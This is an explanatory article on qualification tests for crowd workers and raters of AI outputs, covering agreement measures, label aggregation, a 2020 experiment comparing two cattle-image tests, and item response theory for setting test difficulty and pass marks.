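# Reusing one qualification test across tasks: test difficulty, task match and the screening of people who rate AI outputs

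## What a qualification test is and what raters of AI outputs do

A qualification test is a short set of items with known answers that a worker must pass before getting a paid task. Such tests are common in crowdsourcing, where an organisation pays a large number of strangers online to do small tasks such as labelling pictures or translating short texts. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard terms for this arrangement, in which a requester posts tasks on a platform and workers do them. The requester knows very little about the workers, whose skill and motivation vary a great deal, and a test is one way to find out whose answers to trust before paying for thousands of them. Companies that build AI systems face much the same problem when they hire people to judge what those systems write.

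Much of the research on these tests comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that opened in 2005. Amazon shut it down on 30 September 2026. Krista Pawloski, a former worker on the site, wrote in *In These Times* that October that its competitors Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific had been taking its business for years (*What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*).

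### From recruitment to a final label

Platform filters are conditions that a site checks against a worker's record when a requester switches them on. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), a study of whether written arguments help people pick the right answer to a question about a text, used two of these filters on Mechanical Turk. Workers could accept its jobs only if they had an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 5,000 completed tasks. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers*, a guide for requesters, lists the usual filters, which were approval rate, number of approved tasks, location and the Masters badge. Amazon gave the badge to workers for "superior performance" over thousands of tasks and charged requesters extra for using it.

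The filters are cheap but blunt. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, recruited workers in fifteen bands of approval rate and experience, about fifteen people to a band, and gave them two tasks with known answers. One was to mark every mention of two entities in a document, the other to score the sentiment of ten examples. On the marking task, fewer than a quarter of workers with approval rates below 99% reached the score that Kummerfeld counted as a good effort. Experience was less informative. Among workers at 99% or above, those with more approved tasks did better at marking, but on sentiment the pattern was U-shaped, and with fifteen people to a band some of that may well be chance. (Amazon's guide describes the approval rate as covering only work done for the requester who sets the filter. Kummerfeld takes it to cover the worker's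 whole record, which is the only reading on which it could screen out strangers, since by the guide's own rule anyone with fewer than 100 submissions counts as 100%.)

Requiring a minimum number of approved tasks burdens workers in a way that requesters do not see. Kummerfeld estimated from Reddit posts that workers took a median of two and a quarter months to reach 5,000 approved tasks. Tasks with a minimum approval requirement paid a median of $4.14 an hour, compared with $2.54 across the site, so newcomers had to do lower-paid work to qualify for better-paid tasks.

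Workers who pass the filters then take the qualification test. In the debate study, the test took eight to ten minutes and had five passages of 105 to 184 words, with two four-option questions on each. The pass mark was 90%. Everyone who took the test earned $2, and those who passed earned another dollar. Of the 400 workers who took it, 249 passed, a pass rate of 62%, and 194 went on to do the production task, which is the paid work that the test screens workers for.

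On Mechanical Turk, a requester could store such a score as a number on the worker's account, then open a job only to workers at or above a chosen value. Amazon's tutorial *Create a qualification requirement that workers have achieved at least 80% accuracy* shows how to do this. The software did not tie the number to the kind of task that had produced it, so a requester could set the same condition on any later job.

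Quality control continues after the qualification test. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) groups the measures by whether they come before, during or after the work. During the production task, a requester may include check questions, which have known answers but look like the other items, and drop workers who miss too many. Afterwards, the requester combines the answers to each item, usually from several workers, into one label.

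### Accuracy, agreement and aggregation

When the requester has an answer key (a list of the answers that count as correct), quality is accuracy, so a worker who gets 45 of 50 items right scores 90%. Most production items have no key, because requesters pay for labels they don't already have. For those items, requesters use agreement instead, which is how often workers give the same answer as one another.

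In 2008 Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, worked through a small case. Two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and they choose the same category for 70, so their percentage agreement is 70%. But one of them chose "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times, and two people labelling at random in those proportions would still agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54% of the items. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the two actually reached:

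κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

The correction matters most when one answer is rare. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the example of searching a text of about 19,000 words for the roughly 200 that report the renaming of a gene. If two people each marked 200 words and had none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but measures disagreement, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. It equals 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters score two answers from 1 to 5. One gives 1 and 5, and the other gives 2 and 5. They match on only half the items, but if disagreement is measured as the squared gap between scores, alpha is 0.94, because the gap between 1 and 2 is small compared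 with the gaps that shuffling the scores would produce. Artstein reports that computational linguists have mostly settled on 0.8 as the threshold for reliable labels.

None of these figures measures correctness. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses who agree but are both wrong because they share a prejudice.

The simplest way to aggregate labels is majority vote, but Hettiachchi and colleagues note that it fails when only a handful of very accurate workers have the right answer. The main alternative comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), who showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to use medical records to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true condition. *SkillAggregation* (2024) describes the steps for a yes-or-no label. The program starts with a guess at how often each worker says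 yes when the truth is yes, and no when the truth is no. It treats this guess as correct and computes the probability that each item's true label is yes, given who answered what. It then treats those probabilities as correct and re-estimates each worker's error rates. The two steps alternate until the error rates stop changing or a set number of rounds is up, and each item gets its more probable label.

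*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) presents the outcome as a weighted vote. If yes and no are equally common and a worker is right with probability *p* on both, that worker's vote has weight log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% worker can outvote five 60% workers but not six. A worker who answers by flipping a coin gets a weight of zero.

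The Dawid-Skene method infers reliability from the pattern of answers alone, so if most workers make the same mistake, it can rate the workers who avoid it as unreliable. A qualification test has an answer key, which adds information from outside the crowd. Choosing workers well is therefore still useful when their answers will be aggregated with such a method.

### What a rater of AI outputs does

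A rater of AI outputs goes through similar steps, but labels something a machine has written. In the most common format, the rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. Records of these choices are called preference data. In the other common format, the rater scores a single answer against a rubric, which is a set of written criteria, and might, for example, rate its factual accuracy from 1 to 5. A developer can use either format to evaluate a system, by counting how often raters prefer its answers to another system's or by averaging its scores.

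Developers also use the judgements for training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as four steps. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then uses the rankings to build a reward model, a program that gives any output a score. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that it tends to produce higher-scoring outputs. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference data.

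The usual way to turn raters' choices into scores is to convert the difference between two answers' scores into a probability. If the reward model gives answer A the score *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B the score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

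The reward model then scores millions of answers that no rater has seen, and its scores reflect any consistent habits the raters had. If they tend to favour long answers, the model will score long answers higher. Random errors do less damage. Artstein describes experiments by Reidsma and Carletta in which machine learning coped with a good deal of error spread evenly over the data but failed with a smaller amount that followed a pattern, although the errors in those experiments were artificial.

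Raters can also be reliable in one part of a job and unreliable in another. In a 2009 study that Artstein recounts, four people rated the coherence of a question-answering character's replies on a five-point scale. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.79 overall and 0.79 for the replies in which the character tried to answer the question, but only 0.10 for the replies in which it dodged, which were about half of the total. The raters agreed that the dodges were poor on the whole but not on which were poorer. If agreement can vary that much within a single job, a requester should not assume that a test score means the same thing across several jobs.

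Coyne writes that developers check raters either by comparing their answers with "gold" labels that the developers supplied or by measuring how far the raters agree with one another. A gold label for "which answer is better" is itself somebody's judgement, unlike the number of cows in a photograph.

### One test for many tasks

The usual advice is to write a matched test for each kind of task, meaning a new test made of the same kind of items as the work itself. Giving a new test each time takes money and time. In the debate study, the researchers paid $1,049 in test fees and bonuses, or $5.41 for each of the 194 people who went on to do the job, and the 400 test takers spent between 53 and 67 hours in total on the test. Kummerfeld points out that when screening questions are unpaid, workers who fail earn nothing for their time. A reused test, which is built for one type of task and then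 used to admit workers to another, would save researchers and workers most of this money and time.

One test can screen raters for several tasks only if it measures something that carries over between them. A score may reflect diligence or careful reading, which would help with almost any task, or it may reflect skill with one type of image. There is some evidence that the benefits of a test carry over. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020) found in a small experiment that the harder of two tests led to more accurate labels on both an easy task and a hard one.

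"Harder", however, can refer to a test's difficulty or its strictness. Difficulty depends on the items and can be measured by the share of workers who would get each one right. Strictness depends on the pass mark and is reflected in the pass rate. A test with easy items can be much stricter than one with hard items. If errors on different items are independent, a test of ten easy items that 95% of workers answer correctly would admit about 60% of them if it required a perfect score. A test of ten harder items that 70% answer correctly would admit about 95% if it required only five right answers.

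Task match is how closely the test resembles the job. For *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), researchers wanted people who could find faults in software. They asked five questions about what a program would output if certain lines changed, and set a lenient pass mark of three. The match is partial because both the test and the job require reading code, but only the job requires finding a mistake.

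*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) screened workers in two stages. Workers first had to answer at least four of five reading questions correctly. Because this pass mark was fixed, harder questions would have let fewer people through. Those who passed then wrote two questions of their own, which was the job itself, and the researchers ranked them and kept roughly the top half, a share that didn't depend on how hard the writing was. Replacing an easy test with a harder one at the same pass mark therefore probably makes the screening stricter too. If the harder test also resembles the job more closely, a rise in accuracy could come from the added difficulty, the lower pass rate or the closer match.

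## The 2020 experiment with two tests and two tasks

Morinaga and colleagues at Waseda University in Tokyo studied whether requesters could share one qualification test among several kinds of task. They published the experiment as a short extended abstract, which gives little beyond the design and main figures. They hypothesized that a test would screen workers best when it matched the production task, that a test written for one task would still be useful for a similar one, and that a test would screen better than Amazon's Masters badge, at least for hard tasks.

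### The cattle pictures

All the pictures came from cameras on livestock farms, and software had already picked out the part of each image that showed the animals. In the easy task, called Balloon, workers said whether a balloon-like object was visible around a cow's rump. The object is the fetal membrane, a sign of calving. Of the 2,000 pictures, 372 showed the membrane.

In the hard task, Mounting, workers judged whether one cow was straddling another in each of 1,085 pictures. If not, they chose among four other labels, based on whether the picture showed one cow or several and how much of the animals was hidden. Only 140 pictures showed mounting, and the most common label was "incomplete multiple", with 465 pictures.

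The researchers wrote a matched test for each task. The Balloon test had ten pictures, five with the membrane and five without, and a pass mark of eight. The Mounting test had seven pictures, three with mounting and four without, and a pass mark of five. Workers who passed received a link to the production task.

Four groups did each task: workers recruited without any filter, workers with the Masters badge, workers who had passed the Balloon test and workers who had passed the Mounting test. In each group, three workers labelled every picture. The researchers combined the three answers in a weighted vote, using Dawid and Skene's method to estimate each worker's reliability. They then compared the result with their own labels. The accuracies below are therefore for the combined labels.

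| Group | Balloon accuracy | Balloon workers | Mounting accuracy | Mounting workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.913 | 194 | 0.645 | 40 |
| Masters badge | 0.944 | 24 | 0.528 | 26 |
| Balloon test | 0.932 | 26 | 0.717 | 17 |
| Mounting test | 0.964 | 16 | 0.761 | 19 |

Both test groups did better than the unfiltered group on both tasks, and the Mounting test group did best on both. Morinaga and colleagues concluded that a test could be reused for a similar task and that a test screened workers better than the badge for hard tasks. They dropped their hypothesis that a test matched to the task is always best.

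Without looking at the pictures, a worker could get 81.4% of the Balloon task right by always answering "no", and 42.9% of the Mounting task right by always answering "incomplete multiple". On Balloon, the unfiltered group's accuracy was 53% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score, and the Mounting test group's was 81% of the way. On Mounting, the figures for the same two groups were 38% and 58%, and the figure for the Masters was only 17%.

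Morinaga and colleagues also suggest that tests help more when the task is hard, because the Mounting test group's lead over the unfiltered group was 11.6 points on Mounting and only 5.1 on Balloon. But Balloon left much less room for improvement. The share of wrong labels fell from 8.7% to 3.6% on Balloon, a drop of 59%, and from 35.5% to 23.9% on Mounting, a drop of 33%. The improvement on the hard task was therefore larger in percentage points but smaller relative to the initial share of wrong labels.

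### Difficulty against match

On the Mounting task, the harder test was also the matched test, so its 4.4-point lead over the Balloon test could come from either difficulty or match. On the Balloon task, the matched test was the easier one, but the harder test still had the better result, 0.964 compared with 0.932. The evidence that difficulty matters more than match comes only from this second comparison, between groups of 16 and 26 people.

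We can separate the effects of test difficulty and task match if we assume that each is the same size on both tasks. Let *d* be the number of points that the harder test adds and *m* the number that a match adds. On Mounting, the harder test also matched the task, so *d* + *m* = 4.4. On Balloon, the easier test matched the task, so *d* − *m* = 3.2. Solving the two equations gives *d* = 3.8 and *m* = 0.6, so under this assumption difficulty had a much larger effect than match.

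The calculation treats a point gained at 93% as equal to a point gained at 72%. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is also the formula for weighting a worker's vote in aggregation. Log-odds stretch the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. On this scale, the harder test led by 0.67 on Balloon and 0.23 on Mounting, so *d* = 0.45 and *m* = −0.22. A negative *m* would mean that a matched test made the labels worse. There is no obvious reason why it would, and it is more likely that four accuracies are too few to determine the size of a small match effect, or even its sign. The harder test has an advantage on both scales.

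### What else differed between the groups

That advantage may not be due to difficulty. With only two tests, any difference between them could explain it. The Mounting test was shorter, it had five possible answers where the Balloon test had two, and it required 71% correct where the Balloon test required 80%. Someone guessing at random would pass the Balloon test about one time in twenty and the Mounting test about one time in two hundred. The number of options alone can greatly affect how hard a task is. Mitry, Zutis and colleagues (2016), in *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, cite work by Brady and colleagues in which the share of correct answers about eye photographs fell from 81% to 50% when the number of options rose from two to four.

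The Mounting test also did not require workers to master its labels. Hettiachchi and colleagues advise that a test should cover the different questions in the task and be hard enough that nobody can pass without fully understanding the instructions. A worker who recognised all three pictures of mounting could have passed by labelling only two of the four pictures without mounting correctly, although such pictures made up 87% of the production task.

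Morinaga and colleagues don't report how many people took each test, so the pass rates are unknown. This is probably the most serious gap. If half of the test takers passed the Balloon test and a tenth passed the Mounting test, the experiment would compare a lenient screen with a strict one, and an easy test with a higher pass mark might have worked as well as the Mounting test. Other researchers have reported such figures. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), where workers marked disease names in medical texts, 346 people took the qualification test, and 145 passed and did at least one piece of the work.

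It is also unclear how workers were divided between the two tests. The abstract describes them as "assigned" to a test but does not mention random assignment. If the researchers posted the tests at different times, or let workers choose between them, different kinds of people may have taken each. Those who passed then had to follow a link to the production task, and some probably didn't, as happened in the debate study. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), an experiment in which workers marked cells in images, notes the risk of this attrition bias in its own results, since quality could be measured only for people who had chosen to work. In the cattle experiment, the extra step could explain part of the test groups' lead over the unfiltered group. It matters less for the comparison between the two tests, because both groups went through it.

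The groups also differed in how much work each person did. Every group produced three labels per picture, or 6,000 labels on Balloon, so people in smaller groups did more each. On Balloon, the average was 31 labels per person in the unfiltered group, 231 in the Balloon test group, 250 among the Masters and 375 in the Mounting test group, and accuracy rose in the same order. On Mounting, accuracy did not consistently rise with labels per person. The Masters averaged more labels than the unfiltered workers (125 against 81) but were less accurate, and the Balloon test group averaged more than the Mounting test group (191 against 171) but was less accurate.

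Practice might explain the order on Balloon, but there is little evidence that workers improve with practice. The disease study found only a weak positive correlation between the number of tasks a worker did and the quality of the work. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed workers over long periods of labelling and found that each worker's accuracy stayed fairly constant.

Aggregation is a more likely explanation. The Dawid-Skene method estimates how often each worker says yes when the correct answer is yes. An unfiltered worker with 31 Balloon pictures would have seen about six that showed the membrane, which is very little data for that estimate. A worker with 375 would have seen about 70. The method could therefore weight the votes of the Mounting test group more accurately than those of the unfiltered group, and the labels would be somewhat better even if the workers were equally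 good.

Aggregation also makes it hard to tell how accurate the individual workers were. If the three workers on each Balloon picture made independent errors and a simple majority decided the label, workers who were each right 84.1% of the time would produce labels with 93.2% accuracy, and workers who were each right 88.6% of the time would produce labels with 96.4% accuracy. The 3.2-point gap between the two test groups' labels would then correspond to a 4.5-point gap between their workers. These figures are rough because the actual vote was weighted, but a requester who plans to collect only one answer per item should expect considerably lower accuracy than the table shows.

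### Thousands of labels from a few dozen people

Morinaga and colleagues report that all three filtered groups differed from the unfiltered group at *p* < 0.01 on a chi-square test, which here would compare counts of right and wrong labels. They don't specify whether they counted pictures or each worker's separate answers. If they counted pictures, which is the natural reading of a table of aggregated labels, the Balloon test group's lead over the unfiltered group on the Balloon task has a *p*-value of about 0.025, which is above their threshold. If they counted separate answers, the *p*-value would fall below it. When pictures are counted, the difference between the two tests has *p* ≈ 0.02 on the Mounting task and *p* far below 0.01 on the Balloon task.

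Both ways of counting wrongly treat thousands of labels as independent evidence, although each filtered group had between 16 and 26 people. A worker who has the wrong idea of what the membrane looks like will get many pictures wrong for the same reason. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* allowed for this by grouping the labels by worker before judging which differences were larger than chance would explain.

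The disease study gives a rough idea of how much that matters. Among workers who had passed its test and annotated more than ten texts, individual scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.078. If the cattle workers varied as much, chance differences in who was in each group would give the gap between the two test groups a standard error of about 2.5 points on Balloon and 2.6 on Mounting. The observed gaps of 3.2 and 4.4 points would then be 1.3 and 1.7 standard errors, and neither would be statistically significant alone. Their average, 3.8 points, would be about 2.1 standard errors from zero if nobody worked on both tasks.

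This calculation takes its spread from a different task and applies it to aggregated labels, so the exact figures mean little. It also assumes that everyone in a group did an equal share of the work. In the disease study, 23 of the 145 workers annotated more than 100 texts each and 65 annotated ten or fewer. If the work on the cattle pictures was as uneven, a few people may have determined each group's result. It is therefore reasonable to think that the harder test has an advantage, but this is far less certain than *p* < 0.01 suggests.

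An experiment on eye photographs shows how much such results can vary when researchers repeat an experiment. Mitry, Peto and colleagues (2013), in *Crowdsourcing as a Novel Technique for Retinal Fundus Photography Classification*, had Mechanical Turk workers sort 100 photographs of the retina into normal and abnormal, and ran every recruiting condition twice. In the cheapest condition, which had no filter, about 67% of answers were correct in the first run, with 152 workers, and 76% in the second, with 69. The pictures, instructions and pay were the same in both runs. These figures are for individual answers, which vary more than aggregated ones, but the difference of about nine points is twice the size of either gap between the two cattle tests.

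Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the cattle experiment, at least in English. The nearest later work, *Worker Qualifications for Image-Aesthetic-Assessment Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kato et al., 2023), addresses a different question. Kato and colleagues had workers score photographs for beauty and compared the average scores with those in an existing collection, where each picture had about 210 ratings. They used only platform filters and noted that known answers are difficult to prepare for a subjective task. With no filter, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.29. Requiring an approval rate above 95% and more than 100 approved tasks, a common filter, raised it only to 0.32, while requiring a rate above 98% and more than 5,000 tasks raised it to 0.43. The stricter filter seems to have helped more than the lenient one, though it had nothing to do with photography.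 This is some reason to suspect that strictness also affected the results of the cattle experiment, but Kato and colleagues presented their study as work in progress.

### The Masters badge

In the cattle experiment, the Masters scored 0.944 on Balloon, above the 0.932 of workers who had passed the matched test. On Mounting they came last, 11.7 points below workers recruited with no filter. Morinaga and colleagues take this as support for their third hypothesis, that the Masters qualification may not be enough for hard tasks that require some domain knowledge.

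Amazon did not publish the criteria for the badge. *Lessons Learned from Crowdsourcing Complex Engineering Tasks* reports that many workers disliked the badge, partly because they couldn't work out how to earn it, and thought requesters were foolish to pay extra for it. The researchers learned this by spending more than 60 hours on workers' forums.

The closest parallel to the Mounting result is the 2016 study by Mitry and colleagues, in which workers sorted retinal photographs into healthy and unhealthy. One group had no badge, another consisted of Masters, and the third had no badge but had to get at least 80% right on 16 practice pictures, with feedback, before starting. The practice round was in effect a matched test with some training. Mitry and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen unhealthy picture gets a higher score for disease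 than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Masters scored 0.89, the group with neither badge nor test 0.93 and the group with the practice test 0.94.

The Masters came first by another measure in the same study, with an accuracy of 64% against 55% to 57% for the other groups. The practice test also had a drawback, because workers who had passed it called too many healthy eyes unhealthy. A majority of them got only 62.5% of the healthy pictures right, compared with at least 90% for the other groups. Each group had between 19 and 25 people, so the study is no larger than the cattle experiment. Its ranking of the groups also depends on which kind of error matters more.

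Filtering workers by their approval records has given mixed results on medical pictures, so a good record on other tasks doesn't reliably show that someone can learn to read an unfamiliar kind of picture. In the 2013 retina experiment, a moderate filter (at least 500 tasks with 90% approval) gave the highest area under the curve in both runs, 0.757 and 0.806. The strictest filter (at least 5,000 tasks with 99% approval) gave the lowest, 0.701 and 0.671, because those workers also mistook many healthy eyes for unhealthy ones. *Crowdsourcing as a Screening Tool to Detect Clinical Features* (Mitry, Peto and colleagues, 2015) had workers look for signs of glaucoma in 127 photographs. The same moderate filter made no clear difference there, with the area under the curve between 0.62 and 0.64 whether or not it was used.

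Results conflict for surveys, where the main risk is that people don't read the questions. Rouse (2019), in *Reliability of MTurk Data from Masters and Workers*, gave a personality test and a test of cognitive abilities to samples with and without the Masters badge, and the Masters' data were no more reliable on either test. Trenge and Griffith (2024), in *Master Turkers*, found that Masters did worse. Their answers to a self-esteem questionnaire had an internal consistency of 0.34, compared with 0.76 for people without the badge. But Trenge and Griffith relied on people to report whether they had the badge, and half of the sample claimed it. Nearly a fifth of the self-described Masters had been on the site for less than six months, so it is doubtful that all of them had it.

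Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, had the platform check which workers held the Masters badge. They asked each question twice in different words and added five simple checks, such as whether a runner who finishes a marathon in extreme heat is likely to be tired. At least 90% of Masters answered all five correctly, compared with fewer than 20% of workers recruited without the badge. The correlation between answers to the two versions of the questions averaged about 0.7 for Masters and 0.11 for workers recruited with no requirements. They also point out that the internal consistency measure used in the earlier comparisons can give careless people high scores, because someone who gives nearly the same answer to everything looks consistent.

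They collected their data in 2024, when the quality of unscreened workers on the site had already fallen. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues, 2021) is a better guide to the time of the cattle experiment, because it reports a survey of 564 Masters between December 2019 and February 2020. The paper stresses that 22% failed at least one attention check. Most of these failures were on a check that required people to "strongly agree" that they had paid enough attention, so a worker who merely agreed would fail. Only 5.5% failed the questions with an obvious right answer, such as whether they would rather eat fruit than paper, and 4.8% finished too fast. The survey had no comparison group, but these figures suggest that most Masters were paying attention.

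### Diligence and its rivals

Morinaga and colleagues were surprised that the Mounting test worked better than the matched test on the Balloon task. They suggest that a test may partly measure abilities unrelated to the task, "such as how diligently they answer the questions". A careless worker would struggle more with five labels than with two, so the Mounting test would detect carelessness better. This idea also fits the results on the Mounting task, where the Balloon test group beat the unfiltered group by 7.2 points, even though spotting a fetal membrane has little to do with deciding whether a picture is "incomplete multiple". A 2012 study described by Daniel and colleagues offers some further support, since workers who scored higher for conscientiousness on a personality questionnaire were also more accurate.

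The Masters' results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. If most of them were attentive and the Mounting task mainly required diligence, they should have done at least as well as the unfiltered workers. Their labels were only ten points more accurate than answering "incomplete multiple" every time.

The Masters may have worked carefully and still chosen the wrong labels. The researchers' labels were the answer key, and two-thirds of the Mounting pictures had one of the two "incomplete" labels. If several of the busiest Masters had a different standard for what counted as complete, they would have mislabelled many pictures however carefully they looked, and weighted voting cannot correct a mistake that most voters share. Passing the Mounting test would have protected workers against some of this, because its answer key came from the same researchers. This explanation does not account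 for the Balloon test group, which did much better than the Masters without ever having practised those labels. A breakdown of which labels each group confused would help settle this, but the abstract gives only overall accuracy.

Another possible explanation is familiarity with the material. Both test groups had studied seven or ten pictures from cattle farms before they began, and on Mounting both did better than the two groups that had not. But on Balloon, the Masters beat the Balloon test group without having seen such pictures first. Diligence and familiarity also predict different results when the test is reused. The Mounting test should improve labels on a task without cattle if it selects careful people, but not if it selects people who can make sense of a barn camera. Both of the tasks that Morinaga and colleagues tried were about cows, so their experiment could not test this.

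## How difficulty, pass mark and guessing decide who gets through

A test's difficulty, length, number of possible answers and pass mark all affect who passes. The theory that psychologists developed for exams can be used to estimate the size of these effects.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory is a set of formulas for the chance that a particular person answers a particular test item correctly. The version that allows for guessing is

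P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the person's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. Average ability is usually 0 on this scale, and nearly everyone falls between −3 and 3. The discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes *b*. The guessing level, *c*, is the chance that someone of very low ability gets the item right.

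Harris (1989), in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, gives the example of an item with a difficulty of 1.21, a discrimination of 1.12 and a guessing level of 0.12. A person with an ability of 1.0 has a 47% chance of answering it correctly. (Harris multiplies *a* by a constant of 1.7, which only changes the units of discrimination. The other calculations here leave it out.)

If nobody can guess, a person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The answer is hardest to predict at that point, so a requester learns the most from seeing it. On a hard item with *b* = 2 and *a* = 1.5, people with an ability of 1 succeed 18% of the time and people with an ability of 2 succeed 50% of the time, so the item separates these two groups well. But people with an ability of −1 succeed 1% of the time and people of average ability 5%, so a wrong answer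 barely helps a requester tell these two groups apart. An easy item with *b* = −1 and the same *a* separates the two less able groups better, since they succeed 50% and 82% of the time, while the two abler groups succeed 95% and 99% of the time. A very hard test therefore separates the best workers from the good ones but does little to distinguish among the rest.

Psychologists call the amount that an answer adds to an estimate of ability its information. The formula, as de Ayala (2022), in *The Three-Parameter Model*, gives it, is

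I(*θ*) = *a*² × ((P − *c*) / (1 − *c*))² × (1 − P) / P

where P is the chance of a correct answer. Without guessing it reduces to *a*²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is 0.5. Guessing lowers the peak and moves it to people slightly abler than the item is difficult. With *a* = 1, the peak is 0.25 without guessing. It falls to 0.17 for a guessing level of one in five and to 0.09 for a guessing level of one in two.

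An item with five possible answers can thus be nearly twice as informative as an equally discriminating yes/no item. Information adds up across items, so if all the items in a test are equally difficult, seven five-label items peak at 1.19 and ten yes/no items at 0.90. The Mounting test may therefore have been a better measure than the longer Balloon test because it offered more answers per item. These figures assume that people who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options. According to de Ayala, the guessing level is typically lower than this assumption implies, because some wrong answers are more attractive than others.

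Difficulty should depend on which workers the requester wants to tell apart. The most useful items for turning away the weakest fifth are easy ones that peak at an ability of about −0.8, while keeping only the top tenth calls for items that peak at about 1.3. Guessing shifts the peak of a yes/no item with *a* = 1 upward by about half a unit, so these items should be that much easier than the chosen cut-off.

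Few requesters could estimate these numbers for their own tests. Harris puts the minimum at roughly 1,000 test takers for the full formula and 200 for the simplest version, which lets only difficulty vary. All versions also assume that the answers depend on a single ability, which Harris thinks is seldom if ever true. The formula is still a useful guide to choosing items, and a requester can roughly estimate each item's difficulty by trying it on a few dozen people and counting how many answer correctly.

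### Luck on a short test

A worker who flips a coin on each of the ten Balloon items has a 5.5% chance of passing, because 56 of the 1,024 equally likely answer patterns have at least eight right. Someone who picks at random among the five labels on each Mounting item has a 0.47% chance of getting at least five of seven right. Giving the same answer to every item fails both tests.

Partial knowledge makes guessing much more effective. A worker who always recognised mounting but guessed evenly among the other four labels would get three items right and have a 26% chance of guessing at least two of the remaining four correctly, which is enough to pass.

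Luck also affects workers who are trying to answer correctly. The table shows the chance of passing for workers with different true accuracies, meaning the share of such items they would get right in the long run. The first two columns of chances use the lengths and pass marks of the cattle tests. The last column is for a test five times as long as the Mounting test that requires the same proportion of correct answers.

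| True accuracy | 8 of 10 needed | 5 of 7 needed | 25 of 35 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 32% | 4% |
| 75% | 53% | 76% | 76% |
| 90% | 93% | 97% | over 99% |

With seven items, nearly a third of the 55% workers pass and a quarter of the 75% workers fail. With 35 items, the 75% workers are as likely to pass as before, but almost none of the 55% workers do. Harris gives an example of such noise in simulated data, where the true abilities are known. On a 14-item test, a person with an ability of 0.64 got six items right, while one with an ability of −0.47 got seven.

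The Mounting test also had the more lenient pass mark. At every accuracy in the table, a worker is more likely to get five of seven right than eight of ten. The test could be stricter overall only if its items were harder, and they probably were hard enough to make it so. Suppose a typical worker labels 90% of yes/no pictures and 65% of five-label pictures correctly, which is close to the accuracy of the unfiltered groups' combined labels. That worker would have a 93% chance of passing the Balloon test and a 53% chance of passing the Mounting test. Individual workers are less accurate than combined labels, so the real pass rates were probably lower, but these figures give some reason to think the harder test admitted a smaller share of those who took it.

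All these calculations assume that a worker is equally accurate on every item. Burrell and Schoenebeck tested that assumption in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, using seven sets of yes/no labels from real crowd workers, and rejected it. Most workers were noticeably better at one of the two categories, though not all at the same one. The median gap between a worker's accuracies on the two categories was 41 percentage points for pictures of birds and 38 for the mood of tweets. For film reviews it was only 6.5 points, and chance alone would have produced a gap of about five.

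Such gaps matter when a test and its production task contain the two categories in different proportions. Half of the Balloon test pictures showed the fetal membrane, but fewer than a fifth of the production pictures did. A worker who is right on 95% of pictures with the membrane and 55% of those without would be expected to score 75% on the test, and so would a worker with those two figures reversed. On the production task, the first would be right 62% of the time and the second 88%. Scoring the two categories separately would help tell these workers apart, though five items of each is very few to judge them on.

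### Strictness and validity

When a requester compares two tests by the accuracy of the people they admit, the result depends on both each test's predictive validity (the correlation *r* between its scores and later performance) and the share of test takers it admits.

Employers faced this problem long before crowdsourcing. *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection* (Roach, 1984), a review for the US Air Force, traces the first well-known treatment of it to Taylor and Russell in 1939. They showed that even a slightly valid test could raise the share of successful employees above that from random hiring.

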